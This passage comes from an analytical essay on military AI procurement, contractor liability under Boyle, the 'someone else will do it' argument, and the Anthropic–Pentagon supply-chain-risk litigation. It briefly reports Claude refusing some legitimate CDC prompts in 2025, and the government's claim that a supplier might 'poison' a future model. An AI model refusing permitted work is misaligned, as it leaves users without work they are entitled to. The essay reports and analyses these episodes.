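None of this proves that suppliers lobby against treaties on autonomous weapons. That would take separate evidence, such as a disclosure form that lists the treaty talks or a company's submission to them. A company can profit from the absence of a treaty without working to prevent one, and governments have their own military reasons for refusing to sign.

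People also move between the companies and the Pentagon. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025, a job that includes overseeing how the Army buys equipment. He promised to give up his remaining stock and stay out of most matters affecting Anduril's finances. The Army commissioned Sankar and executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it on AI, and said they would take no part in its contracts with industry.

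A supplier benefits as much from hiring former government staff as from having its own staff move into government. Anduril's chief strategy officer, Christian Brose, was once staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which helps write the annual defence bill.

The military has good reasons to want former industry executives. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, found that the department lacked the staff and tools to check whether suppliers followed its AI principles. But former executives who step aside from one company's contracts can still believe that the Pentagon should buy more software, faster and with fewer checks. Even when sincere, that belief benefits their old employers.

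### Boyle and suppliers' liability

In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies. He argued that the escape hatch opened outwards, so the pressure of the water held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) set out a defence for military suppliers. A supplier isn't liable under state law for a design defect if:

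- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment matched them; and
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The Court reasoned that designing a weapon can mean trading safety for combat effectiveness, and that juries shouldn't second-guess an official who has made that choice. It also expected suppliers to pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government through higher prices. The third condition stops a supplier from gaining protection by hiding a danger. The justices then sent the case back to the appeals court to clarify whether a jury could have found that Sikorsky didn't meet the conditions.

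An older doctrine already prevented members of the armed forces from suing the government over injuries suffered in service. After Boyle, a service member's family may be unable to sue anyone. Suppliers therefore expect to pay for less of the harm that defects cause, so they have less financial reason to look for them.

Justice William Brennan objected that the defence applies even if nobody chose to trade safety for some other benefit. A supplier could miss an obvious flaw, he wrote, and be protected by an official's "rubber stamp". He also noted that, before the Court gave suppliers this defence, Congress had resisted "a sustained campaign by Government contractors" for similar protection, and he cited bills going back to 1979.

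The defence has limits. In April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a soldier could sue Fluor, a contractor whose employee had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that Boyle protects a contractor for following the government's instructions, but not for ignoring them. The three dissenting justices warned that such cases would let judges review military decisions in war zones and interfere with the government's ability to fight. VFW (2026), a veterans' organisation, welcomed the decision. According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, injured people may now be able to sue by showing that a company departed from what the government wanted.

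Applying Boyle to AI could be difficult. The government might specify how often a targeting system must be right without specifying which objects it will misidentify, and a court could find that specification too imprecise. Selling software as a commercial product may also weaken a supplier's defence under Boyle. The Court said that if an official orders a stock helicopter by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way its hatch opens.

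### The case for speed

Suppliers argue that slow buying is itself dangerous. In *The Defense Reformation* (2024), a manifesto he attached to his Senate testimony, Sankar writes that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" and that the United States would have only days' worth of ammunition in a major war. In his view, a country deters enemies by how fast it can produce weapons, because stockpiles run out. Jenkins, who interviewed him for *The Wall Street Journal*, gives two examples: the United States fires $2 million interceptors at $2,000 drones, and its anti-ship missiles would probably run out on the eighth day of a war over Taiwan.

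Anduril's 2022 manifesto, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, traces the delays to the 1960s, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced a "labyrinth of new rules" to make spending efficient and predictable (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *Anduril releases mission document*, 2022). Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, makes a moral argument in his 2025 book *The Technological Republic*, criticising technology founders who claimed lofty purposes "merely to build photo-sharing apps and chat interfaces" when they could have worked on national defence.

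The argument also applies to soldiers' lives. If a device that stops roadside bombs works, people it would have saved may die every month it waits for approval. The Pentagon can move quickly when it has to, as it did with armoured vehicles that protected troops from such bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Shoebridge (2024), in *18 Ways To Leave Your Lover*, found Sankar's diagnosis compelling, though he noted Palantir's commercial interest in it. But regulation is only one possible cause of the shortages. Erin Dumbacher, a former Pentagon adviser, told the Bulletin that the military fell behind in technology largely because it spent so much on wars in the Middle East. Sankar also blames the mergers that followed the 1990s budget cuts.

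His examples support some reforms better than others. SpaceX's cheap rocket supports avoiding cost-plus contracts, but not reducing testing. One of his heroes, Admiral Hyman Rickover, built the Navy's nuclear submarines while writing many of the safety standards he then enforced. Rickover was also a government officer with no shares in the company that made the reactors.

### What testing has found

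Hegseth described his reforms in November 2025 as an attempt "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This makes sense if the Pentagon pays for several prototypes and expects some to fail, but less sense for testing, which exists to reduce operational risk. Earlier that year he had halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing and ended its contractor support. The office is responsible for 268 weapons systems. The companies' general calls for speed don't prove that they asked for this cut.

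Toh and Ayoub collect several examples of systems that did badly outside controlled conditions:

- American start-ups sent AI-guided drones to Ukraine that often couldn't fly as far or carry as much as advertised, and were vulnerable to electronic jamming.
- In reported results from 2024, Maven's software identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow. Soldiers managed 84 percent.
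- In 2021 an Air Force target-recognition system detected missile threats correctly 25 percent of the time when the footage came from an unfamiliar angle.
- Microsoft's augmented-reality headset for soldiers had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023, when a congressman revealed that most of the soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical impairment.

The recognition software has probably improved since then, so those percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The headset also doesn't clearly support either side. The Army bought it through an OT agreement, the fast method that suppliers prefer, and still had no effective prototype years later. The Pentagon's inspector general found that officials hadn't defined how to measure whether soldiers would accept it. But heavily regulated programmes fail too, and Sankar can point to the F-35, which he describes as a $2 trillion aircraft that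 is available 30 percent of the time.

Anduril's record suggests that testing helps suppliers. During a Navy exercise off California, sailors struggled to control drone boats that ran Anduril's software, and the Navy halted work to review safety. Anduril said it later fixed the problem and acknowledged that it is important to catch faults in controlled settings.

How much testing is worth waiting for depends partly on how quickly soldiers would notice a failure. Suppose a new defence against drones would save ten lives a month if it works, but cause thirty extra deaths a month if it doesn't, because units would rely on it and give up other protection. Suppose also that the war will last two years, and that three months of testing would show for certain whether the system works.

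If the system works, using it immediately saves 30 more lives than testing it first. If it fails and soldiers withdraw it after a month, using it immediately loses 30 lives, so the army should skip the test if the system is more than 50 percent likely to work. But if nobody notices the failure for two years, using it immediately loses 720 lives, and the army should skip the test only if the system is more than 96 percent likely to work.

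Soldiers can see a drone fall out of the sky, and Ukraine made only limited use of American drones. It is harder to notice when software mistakes a family home for a military building, especially if the records are secret and the people using the software tend to trust its recommendations. Such software therefore needs longer testing than a cheap drone does.

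## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

AI developers and weapons makers both defend risky work by saying that a competitor would do it if they didn't. Written out in full, this replacement claim becomes an argument with five steps:

1. Somebody will do the work whether or not we do.
2. Whoever replaces us will do at least as much harm as we would.
3. So holding back prevents no harm.
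4. Holding back also costs us money, jobs or influence.
5. So we should go ahead.

The first two steps are predictions about other people, and if either is wrong, the third doesn't follow. The last step also relies on the unstated assumption that an act is only as bad as the difference it makes.

Politicians often use the argument as an excuse. In November 2018, after Saudi agents had murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, President Trump refused to cancel American arms contracts with Saudi Arabia. If he did, he said, "Russia and China would be the enormous beneficiaries". He was arguing that someone would sell the weapons anyway, not that they were harmless.

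AI developers more often argue that the world is better off if they do the work than if a rival does. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a similar reason for founding Anthropic. He thought a careful company could make the whole industry's AI less dangerous than it would be "if we didn't exist".

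### How much harm holding back prevents

Let H be the harm a company would do by taking part, q the chance that someone replaces it if it refuses, and R the harm the replacement would do. Holding back then prevents

H − qR

Suppose a company's work would cause 10,000 expected deaths, and there is a 90 percent chance that a replacement would cause the same harm if the company refused. Refusing would still prevent 1,000 expected deaths, a tenth of the total. "Someone else will probably do it" is therefore a much weaker claim than "it makes no difference".

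If the replacement is more careless and R is 12, refusing prevents 10 − 10.8, or −0.8, so it makes things slightly worse. With these values of H and R, refusing does more harm than good once the chance of replacement is above H/R, or 83 percent.

The formula assumes that the replacement starts at once. If the harm instead builds up evenly over five years and the replacement needs a year to get started, it does only four-fifths of its harm in that period. Holding back then prevents 10 − 0.9 × 12 × 0.8, or 1.36, so a year's delay makes refusal worthwhile again even though the replacement is worse.

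Taking part can also change what rivals do. A new competitor may frighten them into moving faster, or it may show them a safety method they copy. If A is the harm its presence adds through rivals, holding back prevents H + A − qR, assuming the replacement wouldn't affect rivals in the same way. A is negative if rivals become safer.

| Situation, with H = 10 and q = 0.9 | Harm prevented by holding back |
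|---|---|
| Equally harmful replacement (R = 10) | 1 |
| Worse replacement (R = 12) | −0.8 |
| Worse replacement that starts a year late | 1.36 |
| Worse replacement, and taking part would make rivals more harmful (A = 2) | 1.2 |
| Worse replacement, and taking part would make rivals safer (A = −2) | −2.8 |

In a market with many sellers, rivals usually replace only part of what a company stops making. Its withdrawal pushes up the price, so other sellers produce more and customers buy less. Rivals replace roughly s/(s + d) of the lost output, where s is the percentage by which they increase output when the price rises by 1 percent, and d is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases. If s is 2 and d is 0.5, rivals replace 80 percent. If their factories are already full, s might be 0.1, and if d is 0.3, they would replace only a quarter.

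These quantities are hard to estimate, and the company estimating them usually benefits from high estimates of q and R. A company can also easily believe that its rivals are worse. If two developers each go ahead because they think they're the safer one, at least one is mistaken.

### "Better us than them"

Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic is supposed to show that careful practices are possible and then use competition to spread them. He explicitly distinguishes this from building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He gives recruitment as an example of how competition can spread a practice. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

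The spread of safety frameworks fits this account. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked the leading developers for their safety policies ahead of its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was only one cause.

Amodei admits the main drawback, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic can influence others without being in the lead, though less strongly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic's efforts to lead encourage others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade if the industry's best safety practices are still inadequate.

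The industry's history partly supports his objection. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they distrusted Google. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each founder could say that AI would keep advancing without him, and each added a company that the others had to keep up with. Perhaps Google alone would have been more dangerous, since a single developer faces less outside pressure. But anyone who counts Anthropic's safety research in its favour should also count the extra competition against it.

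### Does a replacement excuse the act?

The formula counts only consequences, and many philosophers think something else matters too. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) observed that most people don't take the excuse very seriously when they consider particular cases. Yet it is very hard to answer for anyone who thinks that only, or mainly, consequences matter.

Glover separated this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answered that claim with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans each. Each bandit takes one bowl, and the villagers go hungry. On the next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as before.

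Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm even though nobody can perceive it. He called this the Principle of Divisibility. Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) stress his distinction between discrimination thresholds, where the principle applies, and absolute thresholds, where it does not. The loss of a single bean falls below a discrimination threshold because it is real but too small to notice. Below an absolute threshold, an act has no effect, as when a candidate gets one more vote and still loses.

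The principle is a good answer to a developer that says its model adds only a little to a risk many companies create, but it doesn't answer the claim that someone else will do it anyway. If a bandit stays at home, the village keeps a hundred more beans, but if an arms maker refuses an order, another company may fill it and the world may have just as many weapons.

But Glover thought that refusals have side effects that are easy to overlook. People who act independently make it easier for others to resist pressure and question the powerful. He also worried that if the public accepted that harmless participation is permissible, people would use the idea to rationalise terrible conduct. According to the Pomona notes, he considered whether those who accepted this idea should keep it secret. AI companies have instead published the argument in their policies.

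Another objection concerns fairness. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) notes that Glover assumes an act matters only if it makes a difference to others, while someone who cares about fairness thinks an unfair act is bad even if it burdens nobody. On this view, it is wrong for a developer to skip tests that its competitors run, even if the total risk stays the same.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. This fits the case of five firms that all supply the same dangerous product, but it fits less well when one firm supplies it and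 four others are merely willing to, because those four haven't yet done anything.

Bernard Williams's 1973 example is the closest to an AI researcher's position. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. In the formula, q is about 1 and R is larger than H, so George should accept. Williams thought this answer was wrong because it treats George as equally responsible for what he does and for what he fails to stop others from doing. It would also require him to abandon the convictions his life is built on because of someone else's plans.

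The obvious objection is that George is protecting his integrity at the expense of the people the weapons might kill, who would presumably prefer the reluctant chemist. Williams didn't claim that integrity always comes first. In a companion case, a man can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one, and Williams thought he probably should. The argument is harder to apply to a company than to its employees, since it is unclear what a company's deepest convictions are.

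Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* makes the simpler objection that the excuse would justify almost anything. Nearly every death camp guard could have been replaced, and nobody thinks that made the guards' conduct permissible. The comparison works when an act is clearly wrong in itself. Training a language model isn't clearly wrong in itself, so the case against it has to depend more on its consequences. It then matters a good deal whether somebody else would do it and how badly they would do it.

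### What happens when an arms exporter refuses

The argument is much older in the arms trade than in AI. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls it the "inconsequence argument", which holds that selling arms to an oppressive regime is sometimes permissible because the regime's victims end up no worse off. He replies that such sales often do make the victims worse off. A sale can also express the selling country's approval of the buyer, which weapons bought from another country would not.

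It is hard to count how often another seller fills a refused order, because governments and companies keep many of these negotiations secret. In *Stopping the Legal Flow of Weapons* (2013), the political scientist Jennifer Erickson found that governments that impose arms embargoes sell less to the target on average. This is evidence that embargoes restrain the countries that join them, but it doesn't measure how much other countries sell instead. The evidence from individual cases is mixed.

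In 1963 the United Nations Security Council called on governments to stop arming South Africa, but the call wasn't binding. Britain and the United States largely stopped, and France became the main supplier, selling fighter jets, helicopters and submarines. In 1977 the Council made the embargo mandatory. France then cancelled two submarines and two corvettes it was building for South Africa, and sold them to Pakistan and Argentina. South Africa still bought weapons from Israel and expanded its own arms industry, so even the binding embargo didn't cut off its supply completely. But it stopped France, which Britain's own refusal to sell could not do.

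People who think refusal is useless can point to armed drones. In the 2010s the United States declined to sell them to several Middle Eastern governments, which bought Chinese ones instead. In 2020 the Trump administration relaxed American export policy, partly because of those lost sales. However, the Chinese drones weren't equivalent to the American ones. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them. A less capable drone may do less harm, but it may do more if the supplier doesn't ask how it will be used.

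Replacement was much slower for European fighter jets. After Khashoggi's murder, Germany blocked further sales of the Eurofighter Typhoon to Saudi Arabia. Britain wanted to sell 48 but couldn't alone, because German companies make many of the parts. Saudi Arabia asked about French jets but had not ordered any by January 2024, when Germany dropped its objection after more than five years. An air force that flies one aircraft has pilots, mechanics and spare parts for it, so it can't easily switch.

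If one seller refuses, another is most likely to step in when several countries make a similar product and the buyer can change suppliers cheaply. Many uses of AI meet both conditions. A company that buys a chatbot can often change developers by rewriting a small part of its software, and the leading developer's rivals are rarely far behind. A model is harder to replace if it has no equal or is already built into a classified system. Google's and Anthropic's refusals of military work are the most direct tests of whether another seller steps in.

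### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's.

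There is a reasonable case for this clause. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, refusing them the same help elsewhere prevents little harm, and the refusals also hinder people who defend computer systems. The clause applies only after a rival has released its system, so OpenAI would not have to guess whether a rival will release one.

Critics objected to the clause as soon as it was published (Fortune, 2025). One weakness is that the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone. Suppose five companies have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a sixth releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. If the other five all had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the sixth.

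The promise not to "meaningfully" increase overall risk would limit this, but it has the same flaw as the bandits' excuse. Each of the five might call its own adjustment insignificant if it added only 2 percent to the overall risk, but together they would add about 10 percent. OpenAI could fix this by asking what would happen if every developer made the same adjustment.

Much also depends on how strictly OpenAI applies its own tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis posted online, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

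In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still referring readers to the 2025 version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber risk. Since then it has mostly tightened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes pausing internal training and holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

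### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained a stronger promise. The 2023 version, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

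Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In the latest version, 3.4 (2026), Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

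The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix sets out when Anthropic will hold back because of its position relative to competitors. The two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
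|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their overall level of safety, delaying if necessary |
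| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises fit the formula quite well. When nobody else is close, q is low and Anthropic will wait. When every rival is careful, R is low and it will wait if it has to. But the appendix contains no promise to delay when one close rival is careless, even if all the others are careful. This could well be the usual case, because leads have been so short that Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up.

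Anthropic has also limited its own use of the argument. If it judges that the industry's AI systems pose a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and a separate trust must also approve the decision if the argument plays a major role. These conditions make the argument harder to use casually, though the people who apply them work for or oversee the company that benefits.

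*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reported a "rather negative" first reaction to the change. It also pointed out that Anthropic wasn't lowering any existing safeguard and had added new risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many outsiders believed the company had broken its commitments. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

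That question is the most damaging objection, because Anthropic's strategy depends on others copying it. Competitors that adopt its good practices may also copy its reasons for dropping a promise. Anthropic also knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so it could have made the pledge conditional from the start. People who relied on an unconditional pledge have reason to feel misled. In the company's defence, a promise it expected to break would have been worse than an honest revision, and it announced the change publicly.

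Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that, despite dropping the pledge, it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly, and that no particular incident had caused them. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

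*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, even though it had been listed on the stock market for just eleven days. One rise in a share price is weak evidence about the long-run cost of restraint, and six weeks is a short pause. But the case counts against the idea that competition leaves a developer no choice. A voluntary pause still differs from a pledge to pause, because outsiders can't rely on a pause that the company is free to end or never start.

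### When the argument makes itself true

The chance of replacement depends on how many other firms would refuse. Suppose five firms can do a job equally well and one refuses. If each of the other four independently refuses with probability p, the chance that at least one accepts and replaces the first firm is q = 1 − p⁴. The table uses 10 for both H and R.

| Chance that each other firm refuses | Chance of replacement | Harm prevented by one firm's refusal |
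|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 0 |
| 50 percent | 94 percent | 0.6 |
| 90 percent | 34 percent | 6.6 |

If all five firms accept the argument, none refuses, and each is right that its own refusal would have changed nothing. If they all expected each other to refuse, each refusal would prevent a lot of harm, so each firm would have good reason to hold back. The argument may therefore be true simply because everyone believes it. When a company announces that it will go ahead if others do, it gives its competitors evidence that they will be replaced if they stop.

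But if one of the five is determined to go ahead regardless, and can serve every customer, the others' refusals achieve little more than a delay. Governments often describe China as this kind of competitor.

A law that binds all five firms reduces q to zero and prevents all 10 units of harm, even if a single refusal would have prevented almost none. So even where the argument excuses one firm, it supports restricting them all, provided the work does more harm than good. In the essay that announced the pause, Amodei asked for federal law because voluntary steps wouldn't reach everyone. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared standards so that caution would not put a company at a disadvantage.

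Such a law has to cover nearly everyone who could do the work. If it binds four of five firms and the fifth has enough spare capacity, customers move to the fifth. European Union governments tried to deal with this in their common rules on arms exports, adopted in 2008. When one government refuses an export licence, it tells the others. A government that wants to approve essentially the same sale within three years must first consult the one that refused, and explain its reasons if it goes ahead. It can still approve the sale, but it can no longer claim it didn't know about the refusal.

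## What happened when suppliers refused military terms

Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 refused terms the Pentagon wanted. If the replacement claim is right, other companies should have taken over the work and done at least as much harm. The Pentagon found other suppliers both times, but one of Anthropic's replacements negotiated its own limits, and government agencies kept seeking Anthropic's newest model after the blacklisting.

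### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts couldn't watch all the video its drones recorded. Software would pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Google joined later that year as a subcontractor. Its first contract was worth about $9 million, but Google employees anticipated in leaked emails that the work might grow to $250 million a year.

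About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms.

Google kept working on the project until its contract ended, so the Pentagon had nine months to arrange replacements. According to press reports, Anduril was working on it by March 2019 and Palantir by the end of that year. Amazon and Microsoft also took subcontracts worth about $50 million in total. There is no public evidence that the project stopped.

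Project Maven then grew much larger. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. The new limit is more than 140 times the value of Google's first contract, though Palantir's system does more, since it helps to choose targets and Google's only labelled video.

The chance of replacement, q in the formula H − qR, was therefore close to 1. Google's refusal prevented harm only if its replacements did less harm than Google would have, which seems unlikely, since Palantir had made no comparable pledge. The protest may have had useful side effects. It probably made the Pentagon keener to reassure engineers, and in February 2020 the department adopted ethical principles for AI, though it had other reasons to do so.

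Google dropped its weapons pledge on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Five months later the Pentagon picked Google as one of its four AI developers.

### Anthropic's two limits

Unlike Google in 2018, Anthropic wanted to keep the military as a customer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

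Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of blocking prohibited uses.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's general AI portal. The department demanded that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth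 ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

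Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote the memorandum justifying it and called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later, on 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and told him "I think we are very close here."

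### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argues that a private vendor shouldn't be able to decide whether its software will perform a lawful mission that the responsible officials have approved. Its reason is that voters can remove the officials who direct the armed forces but not the head of a software company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the "operational uncertainty" when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

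In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. An officer under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

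The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic would add to its two limits. At a hearing in May, the department's lawyer told the judges of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The department said that it had no wish to conduct mass surveillance or to use weapons without human involvement, and that the dispute was about who should set the limits.

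This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weak defence of the blacklisting, because Anthropic had already offered to leave. "Lawful" is also a looser limit than it sounds. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on human judgment. Agencies can buy personal data that they would need a warrant to collect themselves. Anyone who thinks neither a company nor the Pentagon should set these limits alone has a reason to want Congress to set them.

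### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had also denied the company due process.

Judge Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic might shut down Claude during an operation. It argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version, but other AI suppliers could do that too. Michael had also written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although Pentagon regulations assign that job to the under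 secretary for intelligence. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, for the majority, training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without any bad motive.

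Judge Henderson thought the majority had misread the law. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
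| Conduct covered | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| Did the government violate Anthropic's free speech rights? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Agencies can't enforce the government-wide ban, and contractors can do unrelated business with Anthropic | The Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors using it in Pentagon work |

Both readings of the statutes can be right, because the statutes are worded differently. The conclusions about free speech are harder to reconcile, because both cases arose from the same dispute.

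The majority's reasoning could apply to the other leading AI developers. They all train their models to refuse some requests, so even a company that signs an "any lawful use" clause might qualify as a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also cited past refusals by Claude, which Anthropic had since resolved. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes an incident of this kind from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

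Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors that they must continue to comply with the designation unless a court or the Pentagon changes it.

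### Who took the work, and on what terms

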